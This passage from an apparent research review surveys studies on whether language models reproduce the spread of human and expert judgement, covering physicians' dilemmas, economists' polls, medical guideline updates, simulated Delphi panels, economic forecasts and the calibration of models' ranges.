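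Inoshita and colleagues then tried to correct the models' distributions. The best method learned, separately for each emotion, how often people choose it when the model chooses it at a given rate. This reduced the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 14% for Llama (from 0.58 to 0.50), but slightly increased it for Qwen. Such a correction can remove a general tendency to see too much annoyance, but it can't identify which comments people will read in different ways. The distributions all came from repeated answers. Asking the models for percentages might have closed more of the gap, since that method did better in Ni and colleagues' tests.

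### Where in training the spread disappears

Imitation can remove the spread of answers before preference training begins, although the distortion view attributes the loss to preference training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned models on everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. Every training answer came from the same end. Models trained to imitate these answers chose that end on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. The researchers call this default collapse, meaning that the model's answers concentrate on one view when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. It also occurred with preference training, carried over to topics absent from the training data, and affected answers that the models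 wrote in their own words.

With more training, the models also lost the ability to take the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they also couldn't recognise which answer matched the requested view, so they weren't simply refusing. A short round of training on recognition alone raised both abilities in a Llama model from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its default. The two tasks were worded similarly, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, the result suggests that a developer could give an assistant a firm default without making it unable to represent a minority school of thought.

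Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, whereas real post-training mixes many aims. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied a more realistic case in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using Olmo 3, a model whose developers published every stage of training. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

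| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

Imitation reduced variety the most in both assistants. Think had imitated about 2.3 million texts by two other models, whereas Instruct also learned from a broader mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues therefore attribute the difference between the assistants mainly to the training data. That would fit the mathematics of imitation, because a model whose examples all come from two other models learns how those two vary, and the much greater variety of people in the pretraining text fades. On a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety. Making it answer without reasoning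 first didn't bring the variety back.

These figures describe variety in general, and some of what disappeared was wrong answers. But a comparison with people also points to imitation as the stage where most of the loss occurs. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured how widely models' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, were spread compared with people's, where 1 is the human spread. A Llama base model with 70 billion parameters scored 1.22, so its answers were more varied than people's. Imitation lowered this by 0.63, and preference training raised it by 0.05. In these models at least, the distortion view seems right that variety is lost but wrong about the main cause.

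The survey study also limits what can be concluded from Centaur's encouraging result. The study's most accurate model, an assistant fine-tuned on people's survey answers, predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly, but its answers were only half as spread out as people's. It had shifted towards the most common answer for each type of respondent. Training on human data doesn't by itself preserve disagreement if it rewards the model for picking the most likely answer.

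Dierking and colleagues propose setting the spread directly. The developer specifies how often each view should appear, a language model classifies the assistant's answers during training, and a penalty grows as each view's share moves away from its target. In early tests with a Llama model, this brought the shares closer to the target for one value, but for another the model learned to favour one side. A panel's answer distribution could serve as the target, but someone would have to survey the panel first.

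### From the public to physicians

Most of these results concern the public or crowdworkers. In the closest test with specialists, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 medical dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 language models. Each dilemma offered two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Each physician answered once, and each model ten times at a temperature of 1.

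The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, meaning that in the median case they gave the same recommendation all ten times. The models' recommendations also didn't vary more on cases that divided the physicians. The average correlation was −0.005, although a correlation is hard to detect when the recommendations hardly vary. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the options.

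The models' explanations were more balanced than their decisions. Counting values on both sides equally, the explanations mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, such as respect for the patient's wishes. A program that extracts only the recommendation would miss signs of difficulty that a reader of the full answer would often notice.

The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did in the values their choices favoured. Asking several companies' assistants may therefore recover some of the variety that asking one assistant repeatedly does not, though nobody has shown that it would appear in the right proportions on a given case. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, were further from the panel's overall priorities than 95% of the individual physicians. They gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, while the panel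 gave it 44%. On contested cases, a consistent answer from one of these models is closer to the opinion of one rather unusual doctor than to the profession's average opinion.

So models also seem to fail to reproduce the spread of experts' answers, but the physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and the researchers chose cases without a clear answer. On the many medical questions where doctors nearly all agree, a model that always gives the same answer misses little of the spread, and SimBench suggests that post-training helps models match human answers on such questions.

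Models' success at estimating how a group's answers are spread is less certain to carry over to experts. Chandak and colleagues asked each model what it would recommend, not how 25 physicians would split. Models can learn the opinions of Democrats and Protestants from decades of published polls, but far fewer polls cover intensive-care doctors. In SimBench, the five best models were all less accurate at predicting the answers of a specific group than those of the general population, although Hu and colleagues had chosen questions on which the groups differed strongly.

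Fine-tuning on human labels worked best for crowdworkers' disagreements about emotion, but it would be expensive to repeat with specialists. The dataset used for the RoBERTa model contains 58,011 comments, each labelled by at least three people. The physicians in Chandak's study each volunteered about an hour and produced 1,250 judgements in total.

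## Common, contested and recent questions

Models match a panel of experts best on questions where the experts agree and people have written a great deal about the subject. They do worse on contested questions and on recent ones. These two effects are hard to separate because experts often disagree about a subject while it is still new.

### A panel of economists

Since 2011, the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago has polled leading academic economists on policy propositions, on subjects such as trade, taxes and financial regulation. Each economist picks one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or abstains. For *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions, the latest from January 2026. Abstentions make up 17.9% of the responses, which leaves about 43 votes per proposition.

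Gürdal and Torul put the same propositions to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, at a temperature of zero. They told each model that it was an expert academic economist and asked for one of the five answers, a sentence or two of reasoning and a confidence score. They wanted the model's own vote rather than a forecast of the panel's. They didn't try asking what share of economists would agree, which might have worked better, as it did with public opinion on inequality.

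Their target was the panel mode, which on a divided question may be the choice of only 40% of the economists.

| | Matches the mode exactly | Within one step of the mode | Correlation with the panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 0.65 |
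| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 0.66 |
| A single economist, on average | 52.4% | | |

The economists picked their panel's most common answer 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better. A model that copied a randomly chosen panellist would also score 52.4%, and one that always picked the most common answer would score 100%. Gemini 3.0 Flash closed about a quarter of the gap between those scores. Even the models that beat the economists are far from the perfect vote that the theory in *Transcendence* allows.

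The near-match rates are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would be within one step of the mode unless the mode was one of the two extremes. Gürdal and Torul also don't report how often a model would match the mode exactly if it always answered "agree", the economists' most common answer overall.

Models almost never answer "strongly agree". It accounts for 13.1% of the economists' responses, or 16% without the abstentions, but only 0.1% of the models' answers, nearly all from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the models' misses are therefore differences of strength, because "agree" doesn't count as an exact match when the panel's most common answer is "strongly agree". Gürdal and Torul suspect that preference training is the cause, which would fit InstructGPT's hedged answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

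The researchers also argue that the models' written reasoning expresses stronger opinions than their votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a sample justification for each of the five answers, and the researchers measured how closely each model's reasoning resembled each sample. By this measure, "strongly agree" gets 22.3% of the weight. But all five answers get between 14% and 24%, close to the 20% each would get if the measure couldn't tell them apart. The votes inferred from the reasoning also matched the panel's mode much less often than the models' actual votes did, only 28% to 38% of the time. The method may be poor at separating agreement from strong agreement.

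### Whose economics the models echo

The models' votes lean slightly towards market-oriented economists. Gürdal and Torul compared how often a model matched different economists on the same proposition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who represent the market-oriented tradition, 3.8 percentage points more often than it matched economists from most other institutions. It matched economists from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, who represent the more interventionist tradition, 1.9 points more often than the same comparison group. The difference was larger for Chicago and Hoover in 10 of the 15 models.

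This is weak evidence of a general lean. Gürdal and Torul give standard errors for five models, and by a rough calculation, only Claude's gap between the two traditions is more than twice its standard error. GPT-5.2 showed practically no gap. The comparison also seems to count abstentions as mismatches, which would make economists who rarely abstain look closer to every model.

The models' reasoning leans the other way. Claude wrote answers in the manner of Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of Hoover, and the two simulated economists differed by at least two steps on 346 propositions. On those propositions, the reasoning of 14 of the 15 models was closer to the simulated Acemoglu's. But the comparison used no real economist's votes, and AI assistants tend to exaggerate the differences between the groups they imitate.

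Using several models instead of one adds little of the panel's variety. On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. Only part of this gap arises because the models use fewer of the five answers. If everyone answered at random but each group kept its actual answer frequencies, two models would agree about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. Even on the most divisive third of the propositions for the economists, two models agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for two economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

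Chandak and colleagues' more hopeful result with physicians concerned the values behind the choices across many cases. Models can differ in their overall priorities and still give the same answer to most questions.

### Recent, or merely contested?

The models matched the economists less often on propositions published after 2019, and least often on those from 2024 and 2025. Gürdal and Torul argue that the cause is disagreement among the economists rather than the passage of time. For each proposition they calculated the average number of steps between the models' answers and the mode. They then fitted a formula of the form

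error = a + b × year + c × spread of the votes + d × percentage answering "uncertain"

first with the year alone and then with the two measures of disagreement.

| | Year alone | With disagreement | With disagreement and field of economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error added per year (b) | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Standard error of b | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Variation explained | 0.4% | 8.8% | 12.3% |

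Accounting for disagreement removes about 74% of the time trend, and the remainder is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions, not on recent ones.

However, the original trend was small. An increase of 0.007 a year adds up to a tenth of a step over 14 years, and the year alone accounts for 0.4% of the variation between propositions. With a standard error of 0.004, the adjusted trend could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.006 and 0.010. The figures are compatible with the researchers' explanation, but because this range includes 0.007, they don't rule out a separate effect of recency as large as the original trend.

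The models are clearly less accurate when economists disagree. If the share of economists who answer "uncertain" rises by 10 percentage points, the models' average error rises by about 0.08 of a step, as much as in eleven years of the original trend. Every model also did 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points worse on the 134 propositions about what should happen than on the 751 about what is the case.

Gürdal and Torul think this is because a divided profession leaves no single, clear signal in the training text. Two simpler explanations probably account for part of it. Most models seldom answer "uncertain", so they tend to miss when that is the panel's most common answer. The most common answer also depends more on who is on the panel when opinion is divided. With 43 voters, a lead of 40% to 35% is about two people, so a second panel of equally good economists might easily have a different most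 common answer. Even a perfect proxy for the profession would therefore sometimes fail to match the panel.

Adjusting for disagreement at all is also questionable. Economists may be divided about the regulation of digital assets because the subject is new, in which case disagreement would be one of the ways recency makes a question hard. The adjusted trend estimates how well models would do on a new question that divided economists no more than an old one, but someone asking about a new policy usually can't choose such a question.

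### A test at the knowledge cutoff

The economists' votes are public, so a model's training text may include the results of older polls, or articles about them. If the model's predictions rely on that text, its error should jump for propositions published after its knowledge cutoff. Gürdal and Torul looked for this jump with a regression discontinuity design. It fits one line to the errors from the year and a half before the cutoff and another to those from the year and a half after, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

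Gürdal and Torul applied the test to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku because too few propositions came after the cutoffs of newer models. Gemini's error jumped by 0.213 of a step, and chance alone would produce a jump at least that large 2.8% of the time. Claude's error fell by 0.053 of a step, a change well within the range expected from chance. Gürdal and Torul read this as a sign that Gemini relied on memory, while Claude may have been able to generalise, but they caution that the lack of a detectable jump doesn't prove that Claude could.

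Two old models are too few to support a general conclusion about how model families differ. The difference between the two jumps, calculated from the published probabilities, is about 0.27 of a step with a standard error of roughly 0.16, so even that difference could be due to chance. At the panel's average rate of about 60 propositions a year, each line is based on about 90 propositions. A jump could also have occurred if the propositions after Gemini's cutoff were more contested.

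The Gemini result also has a problem with its dates. According to *model versions*, Google retired the last version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2025, yet Gürdal and Torul report its results for all 885 propositions, which run to January 2026. They don't say when they queried it. In October 2026 Google began routing requests for another withdrawn model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to its replacement (Google, 2026). If it did something similar with Gemini 1.5 Pro, some of the answers came from a different model.

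The study dates from March 2026, so it doesn't cover later models such as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and it tested models with optional reasoning modes off. The exact match rates may therefore be out of date, but newer models still have more trouble with items people disagree on.

### Texts that people read differently

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took a classification task from each of 14 published studies in political science, such as deciding whether a text contains moral rhetoric. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 100 texts per task. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts separately, with the same instructions. They counted a text as clear if two of them agreed and as ambiguous if those two disagreed, then checked how often the models agreed with the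 third.

| | Clear texts | Ambiguous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which people agreed more | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven tasks on which people agreed less | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Each text had only two possible labels, so when two people disagree, the third is always in the majority. The figures for ambiguous texts therefore mean that a model sided with a two-to-one majority about two-thirds of the time.

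The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that say yes. It is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the tasks on which people agreed more, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for the rest. Comparing several models may thus show which items are contested, even though asking a single model the same question repeatedly showed almost nothing about which cases divided physicians.

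Vague instructions caused some of the disagreement. For one task, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the people and models labelled the texts again. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models' agreement with the same people reached between 0.54 and 0.64, but agreement fell for two of the weakest models. A model can therefore miss the panel's answer because the question is unclear, and rewording the question may help more than changing the model.

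Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is a modest benchmark, because the people were three students who had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult texts. Subject specialists labelled some of the texts for two of the tasks, and the researchers found no systematic sign that the specialists disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed with each other.

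A similar pattern appears in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), which tested LLM judges on UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Five people rated each model-written reply, for instance on how closely its content matched what the scriptwriter had written. When only two of the five agreed on a score, a judge using a five-point scale gave that score 34% of the time. This rose to 38% when three or four people agreed and to 63% when all five did. For a judge that answered yes or no, the figures were 75.5%, 80% and 93%.

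Ambiguity can't explain all of the judges' errors, though. Even when all five people gave the same score, the five-point judge gave a different score 37% of the time.

### Subjects that few people write about

Specialists can agree completely on something that hardly anybody else has written about. This is a problem for a model that learns from text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted how often facts appeared in OLMo's public training data and found that the model was more likely to recall a fact correctly the more often it appeared.

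Most companies don't publish their training text, so outsiders need a substitute for this count. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, used citations. After confirming that highly cited papers appear more often in two open collections of training text, they gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote them. They scored each answer by

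error = (wrong names + missing names) / all different names in either list

If a paper has four authors and a model names three of them plus one person who didn't write it, the error is (1 + 1) / 5, or 40%. The error exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. Rarely cited papers are also typical, since half of the 1.92 million papers the sample came from had seven citations or fewer. A multiple-choice version of the test suggested that the models had often stored the right names but couldn't retrieve them unaided.

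Models do much better on obscure subjects when they can choose what to write. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about the least known subjects and 39% of those about the best known, but the share of its statements that were correct stayed between about 75% and 79%. *LLMpedia* (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of unverifiable statements grew from 4% to 43%, while the share shown to be false stayed below 2%, though some of the unverifiable statements may also be false.

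Even then, they make mistakes. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, most of them little known. A fact-checking program found errors even in the most advanced models' descriptions.

A survey question is more like the authorship test than an encyclopedia article, because the model has to answer even if it has seen little on the subject. But these studies all tested facts, and a model that knows little about a rare disease might still guess correctly what specialists would advise by reasoning from more common diseases.

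The evidence on expert judgement is less direct. All 15 models in the economics study matched the American panel more often than the European one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 3.2 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul attribute this pattern to training text dominated by American economics. The gap is small, perhaps because leading European and American economists read much the same literature. Models' estimates of opinion were also less accurate for some narrower demographic groups.

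### When experts change their advice

Medicine offers a cleaner test than economics of whether models know experts' current views, because official guidelines record when the experts changed their advice and what it was before. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about such changes. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible but wrong ones and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the old one 15.1%.

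Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, but it declined gradually, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that people have had less time to cite and discuss new guidelines, so these appear less often in the training text. A model may have learned little more about a guideline published a month before its cutoff than about one published a month after. If so, the cutoff date overstates how recent a model's coverage is, and recent questions are hard partly because, like rare ones, they concern material that seldom appears in the training text.

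An earlier study supports this explanation. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested models on the Cochrane Collaboration's reviews of medical evidence, many of which are updated as new trials appear. The models had to say whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Their average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, although their training cutoffs were around 2023. The older reviews appeared most often in OLMo's training text.

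Vladika and colleagues also tested the models on 512 questions on which the verdict had changed. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, but random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce it a third of the time. The models did poorly on these questions overall, and only some clearly favoured the outdated verdict.

Models can get the older advice wrong as well as miss the update. When Guan and colleagues asked what a superseded guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. A doctor who needs to know whether a colleague's decision was reasonable in 2015 may therefore get the standards of a later year.

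### Whether search repairs it

Giving a model the new guideline usually helps a great deal. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization revised its guideline on chronic hepatitis B, using five cases for which the old and new advice differed. GPT-4's recommendations agreed with the new guideline 51% of the time without the text and 91% with it. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, supplying passages from a German guideline on oral surgery cut content errors from 42% to 4%. Overall accuracy improved mostly in the weaker models, since the stronger ones had less room to improve.

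Newer models still leave out some of the detail. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes. For each change, the models received the old recommendation and the relevant text of the new guideline. GPT-5 judged whether each answer identified the change, was clinically correct and included everything that had changed.

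| | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Two clinicians checked 300 answers and found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong. Typical faults included leaving out a condition on who should receive a treatment and stating a weak recommendation as a strong one. Requiring an answer to include the whole change is still a strict standard, because an answer can leave out a detail and be safe. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new text made it repeat old advice less often but didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers.

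Letting a model search for the text itself is less reliable than giving it the text. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two sets of tools for searching the medical literature. On questions about current guidelines, the tools changed accuracy by between −3 and +6 percentage points. In one failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline but also other documents that conflicted with it. The tools helped more on questions about superseded guidelines, where GPT-5 gained up to 14 points.

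*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested assistants with web search on facts that had changed after their cutoffs. The assistants sometimes still gave outdated answers, mostly when they had looked at the list of search results without opening a page.

Web search doesn't remove the advantage of well-covered countries either. In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, DeepSeek with web search followed American guidelines in 24 of 30 cases and guidelines from other countries in 15 of 30. OpenAI's o3 followed them in 27 and 24 cases, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small.

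Search also works only if the experts have already published their view. A revised guideline states what a group of specialists agreed on, so a model can read it and repeat their judgement. When a government announces a new tariff, a model can look up the details the same day, but it still has to predict how a panel of economists would vote.

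## Questions that ask for a number

A government that asks experts how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea needs both an estimate and an idea of how wrong it could be. In the studies of 2025 and 2026, language models usually give a good central estimate but a range that is far too narrow.

### Panels of simulated experts

Organisations that need such numbers often use structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting estimates from experts. The best-known version is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert first gives an estimate and written reasons without consulting the others. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

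Lorenz and Fritz replaced everyone in this procedure with language models. Five copies of a model each received a short description of an expert to play, such as a malware analyst or an intelligence officer, and another copy acted as the facilitator. Most quantities that Delphi panels estimate have no known value, so the researchers first tried something they could check: how often various AI agents succeed at three sets of hacking tasks. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the others and asked for the missing figure. For the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98, with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

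These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a panellist given a stronger agent's score of 60% and a weaker one's score of 22.5% can place the missing agent between them. On one of the three sets, every agent was much better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so predicting the average for each type of task already gave a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71. The models did use information about the agents, since the correlation fell to 0.30 or lower when the researchers hid all the names. But this test had only one round, so it doesn't show whether exchanging arguments helps.

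Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two panels of experts estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in writing malware with the help of AI models of varying ability. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5.0 points on average, and Claude's by 12.8. GPT-5.1's panel must therefore have differed from the other human panel by at least 11.6 points, and its close match with the first was partly luck.

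In the second study, on ransomware, the models stayed near the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts. The baseline was 10 criminal actors. For the most capable AI, the median human estimate was 30 actors, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. In the third study, on ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 with strong warming were about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models were closest to the experts near known baselines and furthest from them on long extrapolations, where people probably need expert judgement most.

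One gap had a simpler cause, an ambiguous question about the average ransom. The briefing sheet for the ransomware study gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. The human experts started from $550,000. In each model panel, four of the five panellists multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, which is the average when victims who pay nothing are included. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the amount paid by victims who pay, every panellist's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000.

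Discussion made this mistake worse. One Claude panellist originally read the question as the humans did and estimated $575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably high, the panellist lowered its figure to $275,000. The Claude panellists never mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons, and the researchers found it only in the models' reasoning traces. They knew to look because they had the human answers, which a company using a model panel to save money would not have.

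Agreement within a model panel is weak evidence that its estimate is right. In the ransomware study, estimates from personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by only 0.5 after the summary. Estimates from the same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the first-round spread and the gap between models as better signs of uncertainty.

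The panellists also gave a plausible range with each estimate. In the test on hacking tasks, where the central estimates were close, these ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals.

### Simulated forecasters and finance chiefs

Economic forecasts offer a longer record, because central banks have polled professional forecasters for decades and the outcomes are public. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini fill in the main American survey for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. Each prompt contained a real panellist's background, the economic data available at the time and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) simulated the European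 Central Bank's survey for 2013 to 2025 with GPT-4o and 2,368 invented personas.

The models' median forecasts were usually close to the human ones. For American inflation, the typical difference was 0.3 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.01 four quarters ahead. The models were also about as accurate as the humans. The table gives the average error in percentage points for the period up to 2023.

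| | Model median | Human median |
|---|---|---|
| US inflation, one quarter ahead | 2.36 | 2.14 |
| US unemployment, four quarters ahead | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| US three-month interest rate, one quarter ahead | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| US three-month interest rate, four quarters ahead | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Euro-area inflation, next year | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Euro-area growth, two years ahead | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Euro-area unemployment, current year | 0.20 | 0.10 |

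Much of this accuracy came from the human panel's previous forecasts. For real GDP in the current quarter, removing the personas from the prompt raised the error by 15%, and removing the current data as well raised it by 37%. When Hansen and colleagues also removed the previous forecasts, the error was more than seven times the original. The model was mainly updating a number that people had recently supplied. It could fill in for a missed survey, but its forecasts would probably get worse if the surveys stopped.

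Personas added little accuracy. In the American study, removing them usually reduced accuracy by too little to distinguish from chance. In the European study, removing them changed the average error by 0.01 percentage points. Forecasts also varied little across the 2,368 personas, though each described a different economist. The standard deviation of forecasts for next year's inflation was 0.24 percentage points among the human experts and 0.04 among the personas. For most questions, the middle half of the personas gave exactly the same figure.

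Language models predict a person's answers much better from that person's past answers than from a persona. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026), GPT-5.4 played chief financial officers of public companies who had answered a survey by Duke University and the Federal Reserve. For 6,075 responses from 2002 to 2025, it predicted how optimistic the officer had been about the American economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The target was the officer's opinion, whether or not it later proved correct.

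In an average quarter, the predictions had 75% of the standard deviation of the officers' answers. That is far more spread than the European personas showed, but it depended on the information the model had about each person.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Variation in officers' answers explained |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One to three | 33% |
| More than three | 49% |

The spread of the model's predictions was only 26% of the human spread for first-time respondents, compared with 90% for people whose earlier answers it had. The model did more than repeat the last answer, because its prediction was still informative after Graham and colleagues controlled for that answer. But on a fixed set of responses, a company profile and web search together explained only 10% of the variation, while past answers alone explained 31%, so most of the spread came from the officers themselves. Someone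 who asks an assistant what finance chiefs think, without giving it their past answers, should expect something like the result for first-time respondents.

The model followed the average well. Its quarterly average and an index of consumer sentiment together explained 72% of the movement in the officers' average optimism. Without the model, the same index and professional growth forecasts explained 32%.

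### When the model may know the outcome

A model asked to forecast unemployment for 2009 may have been trained on text that gives the actual figure. Its accuracy would then not measure how well it forecasts, and instructing it to ignore later events may not help. The cutoff test on economists' votes addressed the concern that a model had memorised the panel's answers. Here the model might have memorised the outcome itself, which could make it look better than the panel.

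Hansen and colleagues told their model to use only information from before each survey. They also asked it to recall the actual figures, and on average its errors were about 17 times as large as when it forecast the current quarter from the supplied data. They conclude that it was forecasting rather than remembering. For real GDP, the recalled figures were 38 times worse than the forecasts. But for 8 of the 22 variables, including unemployment, inflation and interest rates, they were at most 10% worse and sometimes better, so the test can't rule out memory for those variables.

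While American interest rates were near zero, the human forecasters kept predicting a rise within a year, but the model's forecasts stayed near zero until rates began to rise in 2015. This looks suspicious because a model whose training data included the later rates would have made the same forecasts, though so would one that extended the recent past.

The best check uses outcomes from after the model's training. From 1999 to 2023, GPT-4o mini's median was more accurate than the human median for 16 of the 22 variables one quarter ahead. In 2024, after its knowledge cutoff, it was more accurate for only 7. Four quarters are too few to settle the matter. The 2024 results are also suspect because the paper reports errors of 0.00 for the current quarter on eight variables, mostly components of GDP in billions of dollars. It seems likelier that the outcomes had leaked into the data than that the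 model forecast them perfectly.

The European study is more encouraging. Iadisernia and Camassa found no general loss of accuracy in the six surveys after GPT-4o's cutoff. The model's error was larger than the human median's on current-year inflation (0.10 percentage points against 0.01) and smaller on current-year unemployment (0.05 against 0.15).

Graham and colleagues had less reason to worry that the model had memorised the answers, because nobody has published the individual officers' answers and Duke's contract with OpenAI keeps them out of training. The model's training data could still include what happened to the economy later. For the survey of early 2020, the researchers set the cutoff at 14 February, a few weeks before the pandemic shut down much of the economy. Neither the model's answers nor the officers' became less optimistic. This is reassuring, but it covers only one quarter.

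In the Delphi study, two of the three sets of hacking tasks were released after the frontier models' training cutoffs. For the third, the models' errors were 13 to 19 percentage points when they had to recall results without seeing any other results, compared with less than 5 in the main test. For agents whose results appeared after the cutoff, the errors were only slightly higher than in the main test, at 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.7 for Claude. Memory therefore explains little of the models' accuracy in the main test.

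### Ranges that are too narrow

Researchers test a model's intervals by asking for them at a stated confidence level and measuring coverage, the share that contain the true value. If the model's 95% intervals are well calibrated, their coverage should be about 95%.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so a model could not just repeat a published figure. In *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), eleven models searched a collection of news articles and then forecast 1,000 quantities. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller, older models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.

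| | Stated confidence | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, forecasts | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
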